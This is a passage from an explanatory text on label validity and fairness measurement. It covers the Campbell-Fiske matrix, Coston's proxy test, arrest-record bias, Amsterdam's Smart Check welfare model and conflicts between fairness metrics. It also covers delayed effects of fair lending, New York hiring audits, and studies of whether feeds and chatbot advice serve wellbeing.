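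The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was expected because the new label included health and the test measured health. Blood test results would be a stricter check because they are less closely tied to the new label. None of these records measures how much a patient would benefit from the program, and health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most.

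### A matrix of correlations

The hospital study used several measures of one construct. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix covers several constructs, each measured in several ways. It can show whether two labels agree because they measure the same construct or because the same method produced them.

Suppose a hospital takes two labels, physical illness and depression, from its insurance claims. It then sends nurses to examine and interview a sample of the same patients at home. The correlations in this table are fictional, and the figures in brackets are reliabilities (each measure's correlation with a repeat of itself).

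| | Illness (claims) | Depression (claims) | Illness (home visit) | Depression (home visit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness (claims) | (0.90) | | | |
| Depression (claims) | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Illness (home visit) | **0.65** | 0.35 | (0.90) | |
| Depression (home visit) | 0.30 | **0.25** | 0.30 | (0.80) |

Each figure in bold compares two measures of the same construct, taken by different methods. Campbell and Fiske first require these figures to be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Illness passes with 0.65, and depression is weak at 0.25.

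Next, each bold figure should be higher than the other correlations between claims and home visits in its row and column. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed this requirement, even though those other correlations are between measures that share neither construct nor method. Illness passes, since 0.65 is higher than 0.30 and 0.35. Depression fails, because the depression label from claims correlates 0.35 with the nurses' measure of physical illness and only 0.25 with their measure of depression.

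The bold figure should also be higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method. Illness passes narrowly, at 0.65 against 0.60, but depression fails again. The correlation of 0.60 between the two claims labels is twice the 0.30 that the nurses found, which suggests that both labels partly reflect how often a patient sees a doctor. Finally, the constructs should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used, but checking this requires at least three constructs.

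Without the home visits, the hospital might have taken the 0.60 as evidence that physical illness and depression usually go together. It might also have accepted 0.25 as a modest success for the depression label if it had left out the illness columns. A real test of "social intelligence" failed in a similar way. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary sections correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, and each correlated at least as strongly with the matching section of a general mental test.

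The matrix depends on the methods being different, and Campbell and Fiske treat the independence of methods as a matter of degree. In one study they reanalysed, 124 clinical psychologists rated their own personalities and were also rated by their teammates and the assessment staff. Staff and teammate ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.71, but the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before giving their own. Teammate ratings and self-ratings, which were made separately, had a correlation of 0.46. Averaging over several judges may explain some of the difference.

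If two methods overlap, every correlation between them tends to rise, including the bold ones. Researchers can still compare the bold correlations with those around them to see how much higher they are. This comparison works when the overlap affects all the constructs alike, but not when both methods share an error specific to one construct.

### Testing whether an algorithm predicts the wrong thing

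A correlation matrix doesn't show how much correlation is too much. Where schooling is unequal, even a good admissions score will correlate somewhat with an applicant's gender or race. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Predictive Algorithms*, avoids choosing a cut-off by comparing how well a score predicts what it shouldn't with how well it predicts what it should.

The idea of a negative control comes from experiments that look for an effect where none should exist. In 1799 John Haygarth tested "Perkins tractors", metal rods that supposedly drew disease out of the body. He made fake ones out of wood, and patients reported similar relief, so the metal could not be the cause. Economists use negative controls too. If a study finds that a minimum-wage law changed employment before the law took effect, something other than the law is probably responsible.

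To apply Coston's test, an analyst first lists one or more permissible proxies, which are reasonable stand-ins for the construct. For success at law school, these could be first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The analyst also names an impermissible proxy, which the algorithm should not be predicting, such as race. This need not be a sensitive attribute, and for a tool that diagnoses depression it could be chronic pain. Each proxy must have only two values, such as pass and fail.

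The analyst then turns the algorithm's score into a probability for each proxy separately, using a method called Platt scaling. This fits the curve

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(A × score + B))

on data set aside for the purpose, with different values of A and B for each proxy. The step matters because a score that predicts grades is not on the right scale for predicting race. In the law school example below, the algorithm passed the test for race when Coston skipped this step and failed when she included it.

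The loss is a penalty for each wrong or uncertain prediction. A common choice is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the algorithm gave to what happened. If the algorithm gives an applicant an 80% chance of passing the bar, the loss is 0.22 if the applicant passes and 1.61 if the applicant fails.

Coston defines loss discriminance as the case where the loss for the impermissible proxy is higher than the loss for every permissible one:

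loss(impermissible) > loss(permissible proxy j), for every j

With one permissible proxy, the analyst subtracts its loss from the impermissible proxy's loss for each person and tests whether the difference is reliably above zero. With several, the analyst ranks all the proxies by loss for each person, with rank 1 for the best prediction. If there are M permissible proxies and the algorithm predicts everything equally well, the impermissible proxy will have an average rank of (M + 2)/2, or 2.5 when M is 3. The algorithm passes if the impermissible proxy's average rank is significantly higher than this.

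A failed test may mean that the algorithm predicts the wrong thing, or only that the sample was too small to show that it predicts the right one.

### What the admissions test found

Coston trained a simple model to predict whether law students would get above-median first-year grades, based on their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It failed for race, coded as white or non-white, which was the best-predicted for 91% of students.

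The 91% figure exaggerates the evidence because 93% of the students in the data were white. After Platt scaling, a model with no information about individual students would give everyone a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Its log loss would be 0.07 on race for each white student and 0.69 on grades for every student, so race would appear better predicted than grades for 93% of students.

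This problem also shows up in Coston's results for family income, where about 8% of students were in the top category. The model failed here too, barely telling the two income groups apart, but it still predicted income with a lower loss than grades for 92% of students. A better comparison would measure how much the model improves on guessing the most common rates.

The conclusion about race has better support from a measure called AUC, which does not depend on how common each group is. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than chance. It was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar, 0.65 for final grades, 0.63 for first-year grades, 0.54 for income and 0.50 for gender. The figure for race still needs some caution, because preparing the data had removed some records, particularly of non-white applicants.

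Coston also ran a negative control on the test. She treated final grades as impermissible and checked whether the model predicted first-year grades better than it predicted final grades. The model failed, as it should have. This is only limited reassurance, because a test that nearly every model fails would give the same result.

When an algorithm fails the test, Coston advises developers to reconsider what they are predicting and whether to predict it at all. Adjusting the model until it passes would make the test another target to optimize.

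### A criminal-justice case

The limits are clearer with the COMPAS reoffending scores for US defendants. Coston used re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy and being under 25 as the impermissible one, while stressing that re-arrest is a doubtful proxy. Age can be a legitimate input to a risk score, but Coston asked whether the score contained information about risk beyond whether a defendant was young.

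COMPAS did not pass. It ranked people about equally well on re-arrest (AUC 0.70) and on being under 25 (AUC 0.69). How common each outcome was may again partly explain the failure, since only about a third of even the highest-scoring defendants were under 25.

With race as the impermissible proxy, the p-value was 0.0255, which would pass at the usual threshold of 0.05. But testing two impermissible proxies makes a pass by chance more likely, so Coston halved the threshold to 0.025, and COMPAS narrowly failed.

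Even a clear pass would have shown only that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race, and re-arrest may itself be a poor measure of reoffending. The data also left out defendants who stayed in jail, because they could not be re-arrested.

### When both records share a bias

All of these tests are weaker if the two records share a bias. Suppose each record is the sum of the truth T, a shared bias S and an error of its own E:

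record 1 = T + S + E₁
record 2 = T + S + E₂

Suppose the parts are independent, T has a variance of 1, and each error has a variance of 0.5. Without the shared bias, the two records correlate 0.67 with each other, and each correlates 0.82 with the truth. A shared bias S with a variance of 1 raises the correlation between the records to 0.80 but lowers each record's correlation with the truth to 0.63.

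Arrests are a good test case because courts use them to stand for offences and researchers have compared them with several other records. Earlier studies found that the racial mix of people arrested for violent crime roughly matched the mix of offenders in a national survey that asks households about crimes they have suffered. Some researchers concluded that these arrests were a nearly unbiased measure of violent offending, at least with respect to race.

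In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) used police reports to check which of about 3.5 million violent incidents led to an arrest. The incidents took place in 16 states between 2007 and 2016, and each involved one victim and one offender. Police arrested 56% of the white offenders and 42% of the Black offenders. The gap was widest for robbery (36% of white offenders against 19% of Black offenders) and aggravated assault (62% against 44%), and small for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%).

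Much of the gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders.

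When a risk score uses arrests as its label, the label depends on where a person lives. Someone who commits an assault in Nashville is about twice as likely to be arrested as someone who commits one in Memphis. An algorithm trained on arrests from both cities would tend to underestimate reoffending among groups that are more common in Memphis. The direction of the bias also varies by offence. Police tend to arrest members of racial minorities more often for drug and traffic offences, where officers go looking for crime.

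Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower arrest rates in areas with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The researchers could not determine from the data which explanation was right. When they used a statistical model to adjust for each crime's circumstances, the estimated effect of the offender's race changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on which incidents they included, so there is no single correction that a developer could apply to arrest data.

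Police reports have the same weakness as arrest records because the police produce both. Victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019, and the rest appear in neither record. Some police forces may also fail to submit incidents that did not end in an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look higher than they were. The difference between two cities could then come partly from which incidents their police submit.

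The household survey avoids this problem because it includes crimes that nobody reported to the police. But even if the survey and the arrest figures agree on average, they may disagree in a particular city or for a particular offence, and a risk score makes predictions about individuals. Studies that ask people about their own offending come closer to what the label is meant to measure, and they can follow the same person over time. Most, however, cover young people in particular places, such as Philadelphia and Maricopa County in Arizona, so a developer would have to assume that the results also apply to older defendants elsewhere.

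## Does a system that passes a fairness test stay fair in use?

A fairness test usually compares a system's decisions, or its mistakes, across groups such as men and women. Developers run it on past records before the system is used. New applicants may differ from the people in those records, and the system's decisions can affect what happens to people later.

The city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. It tested the program for bias and corrected the main problem it found, but the program was then biased in the opposite direction on live applications.

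### Building Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the applicant's home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

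The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postal codes that could stand in for ethnicity. It also chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect.

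The city took the label, "investigation-worthy", from about 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis of the model by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes two weaknesses of this label. City staff admitted that the labelling left room for subjective judgment, so the model could learn caseworkers' prejudices. The training cases were also unusual because more than half had the label, whereas the old process flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

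### Four measures of the same decisions

Analysts use a confusion matrix to compare groups, counting right and wrong decisions separately. The counts below describe the first version of Smart Check. They are calculated from percentages that Lighthouse Reports published, using 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating (true positives) | 209 | 354 |
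| Flagged, but nothing to investigate (false positives) | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating (false negatives) | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, and nothing to investigate (true negatives) | 393 | 226 |

Each of the following measures treats a model as fair if the figure is the same for both groups.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged ÷ everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
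| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistaken, so someone who looked only at the false discovery rate would conclude the model was biased against Dutch people.

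*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) divides unfairness into three parts: the harm or benefit, the traits that should make no difference to it, and the traits that justify different treatment. This division helps to explain the disagreement. The false positive rate compares only people whose applications were in order, so it treats a faulty application as a good reason for a flag. Statistical parity requires the city to flag both groups equally often, even if one group submits more faulty applications.

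Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easy to measure, since staff only have to check the flagged applications. To calculate the false positive rate, they would also need to know how many unflagged applications were in order.

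However, the false positive share counts everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to exactly 13.70%, the model would have passed the city's test. But the false positive rate, which counts only people who did not need investigating, would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants. The rates would have differed because a larger proportion of non-Dutch applications needed investigating, which left fewer people in the group the rate counts.

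### The first test and the pilot

For the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found roughly the opposite pattern, with more wrongful flags for women and Dutch nationals.

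The city tried to fix the model by reweighting the training data, so that some cases counted more than others. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link in the data between nationality and being worth investigating.

After reweighting, the two nationality groups had almost equal false positive shares, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city did not try to correct other differences. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened the gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still discriminate against narrower groups, such as women with a migration background.

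In mid-2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants. Investigations mostly increased, and they were barely more likely to find a problem than under the old process. The city announced the end of the pilot that November, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consulting firm. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check lists it as "Out of use" and still includes the city's earlier claim that the model treats groups more equally than staff do.

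Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each one alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is correct, the pilot showed gaps between groups but not whether caseworkers would have produced larger ones over the same months.

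### Known and suspected causes

Investigations probably rose because investigation-worthy cases were so common in the training data that the model gave ordinary applications scores that were too high. Lighthouse Reports found that the balance of errors suggested the threshold was too low, and that the city could easily have raised it.

Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but the city did not reweight by gender, so overcorrection would explain the result for women only indirectly. Caseworkers' habits may have shaped the training labels, since their mistakes also fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. But the first model learned from the same past investigations and was biased in the opposite direction. The people who applied in mid-2023 may also have differed from earlier applicants.

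The gap could also be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15.0% of men and 18.3% of women, a relative difference of 22%. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time. Lighthouse Reports also compared several groups, which makes it more likely that at least one gap was due to chance.

Outsiders cannot settle the question with the available data. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned only totals. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly.

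### Why the measures conflict

Reweighting narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but widened the gap in false discovery rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains why a model usually cannot satisfy every fairness measure at once.

Chouldechova examined a dispute over the COMPAS scores, which predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The developer replied that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings were correct, and that the second made some imbalance in errors between the groups inevitable because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

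Her identity links four quantities, which for Smart Check are:

- the base rate p, the share of all applicants who are worth investigating
- precision, the share of flagged applicants who are worth investigating (1 minus the false discovery rate)
- the true positive rate (TPR), the share of investigation-worthy applicants whom the model flags
- the false positive rate (FPR), as defined above

The model correctly flags p × TPR of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share with nothing to investigate, gives the false positive rate:

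FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

Lighthouse's percentages imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants in the test data:

Dutch: 0.470/0.530 × 0.396/0.604 × 0.444 = 0.26

non-Dutch: 0.597/0.403 × 0.333/0.667 × 0.592 = 0.44

If the city had built a model with the same precision and true positive rate for both groups, the first term would still be 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants. An honest non-Dutch applicant would therefore be 1.67 times as likely as an honest Dutch one to face an investigation. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model flags no honest applicants.

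The base rates depend on the label. If caseworkers were too quick to call non-Dutch applications worth investigating, some of the difference between 47% and 60% came from their judgment rather than the applications. The COMPAS figures have a similar weakness because they rely on records of reoffending.

Chouldechova's identity rules out equality on every measure at once, but all the gaps can still shrink together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it compares it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. Suppose Smart Check had flagged only 49% of the investigation-worthy non-Dutch applicants, with a false discovery rate of 36%. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would have narrowed on all four measures in the table. But it would have narrowed because predictions for non-Dutch applicants got worse, so smaller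 gaps don't necessarily mean a better system.

### When decisions change the outcome

A prediction can also stop meeting a fairness standard because people act on it. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts whether loan applicants will become homeowners. Low-income applicants have a 30% chance of becoming homeowners without a loan and an 81% chance with one. Lenders normally approve 30% of these applicants, so a prediction that a low-income applicant will not become a homeowner is right 55% of the time, for both men and women.

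Suppose lenders see these predictions and, to help the poorer group, approve 80% of its low-income applicants. Many more of them become homeowners, and the same prediction is now right only 29% of the time for that group. The model has become less fair by this measure even though the group is better off. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend judging such predictions against what would have happened without the loan, though nobody can observe this directly for people who received one.

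This probably does not explain what happened in Smart Check's pilot, since flagging an application doesn't change whether it already contained an error. The problem also doesn't affect statistical parity as long as the same kinds of people apply, because statistical parity is calculated without considering what happens to them. For the same reason, a system can keep satisfying statistical parity while it harms people.

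Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this possibility with a model of bank lending. In their simulations, a borrower who repays gains 75 credit points and one who defaults loses 150. A rejected applicant's score stays the same. If q is the probability of repayment, the expected change from a loan is

75q − 150(1 − q) = 225q − 150

A loan raises a borrower's score on average only when their chance of repaying is above two thirds. If the chance is 80%, the score rises by an average of 30 points, and if it is 50%, the score falls by an average of 37.5.

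In a group of 100 people, 40 might have an 80% chance of repaying a loan and 60 a 50% chance. Lending to the first 40 would raise the group's average score by 12 points. If statistical parity led the bank to make 80 loans, the extra 40 would lower the average by 15 points, leaving it 3 points lower than if the bank had made no loans to the group.

When a default costs a bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even at a repayment probability of 80%. A bank that cares only about profit therefore turns away people with a probability between 67% and 80%, even though a loan would help them on average. A fairness rule that makes the bank lend to them raises the group's average score, but the same rule may push lending below 67%, where loans do harm on average.

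Liu and colleagues simulated these policies using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When it lost ten times as much, they did not, because the bank was cautious enough to keep lending below the harmful level. A rule that equalised true positive rates caused no decline in either case. Their theory shows that this rule can cause harm in other populations, and can make a bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no fairness rule.

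The credit scores were real, but the 75-point gain and 150-point loss were assumptions, as was the idea that rejection leaves a score unchanged. If rejection lowered a score by 50 points, a loan would be better than rejection whenever q was above 44%. Liu and colleagues also examined measurement error and found that fairness rules cause harm in fewer situations when a bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay.

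Fairness rules performed better in later simulations. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated lending over time and found that statistical parity at first harmed the advantaged group but eventually left both groups better off. An evaluation that ended early would have recorded only the initial harm.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, found that a fairer policy can also be better for the bank. Lending to an applicant just below the break-even point costs the bank little today, and an applicant who repays may come back as a safer customer. They simulated 500,000 applicants and gave fairness, defined as a low rejection rate for the worse-off group, a weight from 0 to 1. With the same 75-point gain and 150-point loss, and a 50-point loss for rejection, for every weight below about 0.19 some higher weight did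 at least as well on both the bank's losses and the rejection rate, and better on one of them.

That result depended on the definition of fairness. When Valdrighi and colleagues instead tried to equalise rejection rates, the policy also raised the credit score that white applicants needed, from about 600 to as much as 700. White applicants were the majority, and the bank's extra losses on them outweighed its gains on Black applicants.

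In another simulation, applicants' scores fell after a default and could never rise. Lending to more Black applicants who were likely to default made them less qualified, but the bank's accuracy after deployment improved because it could now correctly reject more of these applicants. A developer who monitored only accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the harm.

### What New York's hiring audits leave out

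Since July 2023, New York City has prohibited employers from screening candidates with automated tools that have not had a bias audit. The rules for Local Law 144 centre on the impact ratio, which auditors calculate by sex and by race or ethnicity:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.80. The ratio measures statistical parity, and an auditor can calculate it without knowing how anyone performs at work.

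Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 in each group could do it well. A tool selects 30 men, all of them capable. It cannot tell which women are capable, so it effectively picks 30 at random, of whom about 12 are capable. The impact ratio is 1, the best possible score, but a capable man has a 75% chance of selection, compared with 30% for a capable woman. If the employer hires everyone the tool selects, about 18 women will start jobs they cannot do well, which may harm their careers and make the employer less willing to hire women.

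To detect this, an auditor would need to follow the people the tool selected and find out whether the rejected candidates could have done the job. The second part is especially hard because the employer has no performance records for people it rejected. The ratio also leaves out people who never applied.

Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, reached a similar conclusion in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she found that fairness methods can measure a difference in how often a tool selects men and women, but cannot determine whether the difference is justified, which population to compare against or what the consequences are for the women. She also objects to simply requiring equal selection, because a developer can meet that requirement in countless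 ways, many of them unrelated to the reason for wanting equality.

### The case for fairness metrics

These limits are a reason to measure more, because a city that measures nothing can miss the kind of bias Amsterdam found. Amsterdam detected its first model's bias against non-Western applicants before the model affected anyone, and it stopped the pilot after about 1,600 applications. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years.

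The city saw the pilot's result because it calculated the same metric again on live applications. If it had stopped testing after the reweighting, it would have had only the good result. But repeating the test is not enough if the label is wrong. The health-cost algorithm, for example, was well calibrated on cost but not on health.

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates, raised a stronger objection. It told the city in March 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on them was disproportionate. Comparing groups cannot answer this objection, because a system could burden every group equally and still not be worth the burden. De Zwart suggested aiming instead to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

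When the city abandoned Smart Check, it went back to relying on the caseworkers whose bias it had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that this was also a decision in favour of a biased process. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare system, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

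## Do systems meant to serve wellbeing improve it?

Amsterdam could compare its model's flags with what investigators found in each application. A company that says its product supports wellbeing has no comparable record. Its usage logs and ratings mostly show whether people like the product. To learn whether the product improves users' wellbeing, researchers have to ask them about it later and compare their answers with those of people who did something else.

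### Three theories and their measures

Philosophers commonly sort theories of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well if it contains more pleasure than suffering. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well if the person living it gets what they want, or would want if well informed. Others hold that certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge and health, benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

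Theories of wellbeing can disagree about a single conversation. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding, and it assures him that he was. A hedonist would count his relief as a gain, at least for that evening. For a desire theorist, it depends on whether he cares more about reassurance or about being on good terms with his sister. On an objective list theory that includes close relationships, the chatbot's answer may have harmed him even if he never regrets skipping the wedding.

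| Theory | What to measure | A scale that researchers use |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | How people feel, preferably at several points in time | The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), on which people rate how strongly they feel each of 20 emotions |
| Satisfied desires | Whether people have the life they want | The Satisfaction with Life Scale, five statements that people agree or disagree with |
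| A list of goods | Each good separately | The PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment |

Questionnaire scores match wellbeing only loosely. People may say they are satisfied with life because they are in a good mood, or because they have stopped hoping for more. Trials also use short screening questionnaires for mental illness, such as the PHQ-2 for depression and the GAD-2 for anxiety, where a score of 3 or more suggests a clinical problem. Researchers often combine several scales into one score so that they don't have to choose a theory of wellbeing, but the combined score can stay level while mood improves and relationships get worse.

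### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited research suggesting that keeping in touch with friends on social media is good for people, while passively reading articles and watching videos may not be. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site.

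In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents how Facebook scored posts. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how closely the people knew each other. Before that adjustment, a holiday photograph with 100 likes would earn 100 points, and a political post with ten likes and ten substantial, furious comments would earn 310.

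Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew a response. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative. In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. According to The Washington Post, the company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were just as active as before.

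These findings concern what people posted and saw. They suggest that the score was a poor measure of meaningful interaction, but they do not show whether the average user became happier or unhappier.

### What feeds promote and what people value

Researchers outside a platform can ask its users what they think of the posts it picks for them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled these tweets and asked the person about each one.

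The users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected, and those tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. People reported more happiness in response to the algorithm's choices, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall. On a hedonist view, which judges wellbeing by pleasant and unpleasant feelings, these emotional results alone do not show whether the algorithm helped or harmed users.

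In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared people's feeds with what those people said mattered to them in life. They recruited 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. Participants said how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. A language model trained on human ratings then identified the values in each post.

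The main results are correlations between rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so people tend to follow accounts that share their outlook. The correlation between users' values and the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts was −0.150. This negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive (0.037), so the mismatch may not apply to both parties.

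Replies may explain part of it. People tended to like and repost content that matched their values, but Democrats' replies tended slightly toward content that conflicted with theirs, probably because people reply to posts they object to. X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If the algorithm treats an angry reply as interest, it will show the person more of what made them angry. Epstein and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that needs a causal test. Their engagement data consisted of 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

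Some accounts of the study go beyond its data. According to Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You*, a summary for general readers, the feed drifts further from what people care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour. Epstein and colleagues did not compare better and worse versions of the algorithm, so they could not have observed this drift.

A mismatch with people's values doesn't necessarily harm them, since reading posts from the other political side may teach them something. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets users said they wanted, it contained less anger and hostility but possibly more content that agreed with the users' politics.

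*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* provides more direct evidence. It compares a recommendation algorithm based on what people actually wanted with one based on what they ideally wanted. People enjoyed the first algorithm's recommendations more and were more likely to choose them, so a company that judged the algorithms by clicks would have picked the first. But people felt better off with the second, thought their time was better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

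### A trial of personal advice

People now also ask chatbots for advice about their health, jobs and relationships. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps, using a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. They ran the trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

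Participants filled in questionnaires about their mood and wellbeing and then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, one of the most popular models at the time. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions. In eight, participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These conditions covered every combination of three settings: a minimal or safety-oriented prompt, general or actionable advice, and access or no access to the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, participants talked about their hobbies and interests. Everyone repeated the questionnaires straight afterwards, and about 95% did so again two to three weeks later.

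In the eight advice conditions, 75.6% of participants said at follow-up that they had taken the chatbot's advice. People with serious problems were not much more careful, as 62% of those with problems of "very high" severity also reported following the advice.

The advice seemed mostly safe. A filter checked every message and replaced any that looked harmful. The researchers reviewed the blocked messages and judged 0.09% of the chatbot's output potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one such message. Ordinary users don't have this filter, so the trial doesn't establish that the public product is safe.

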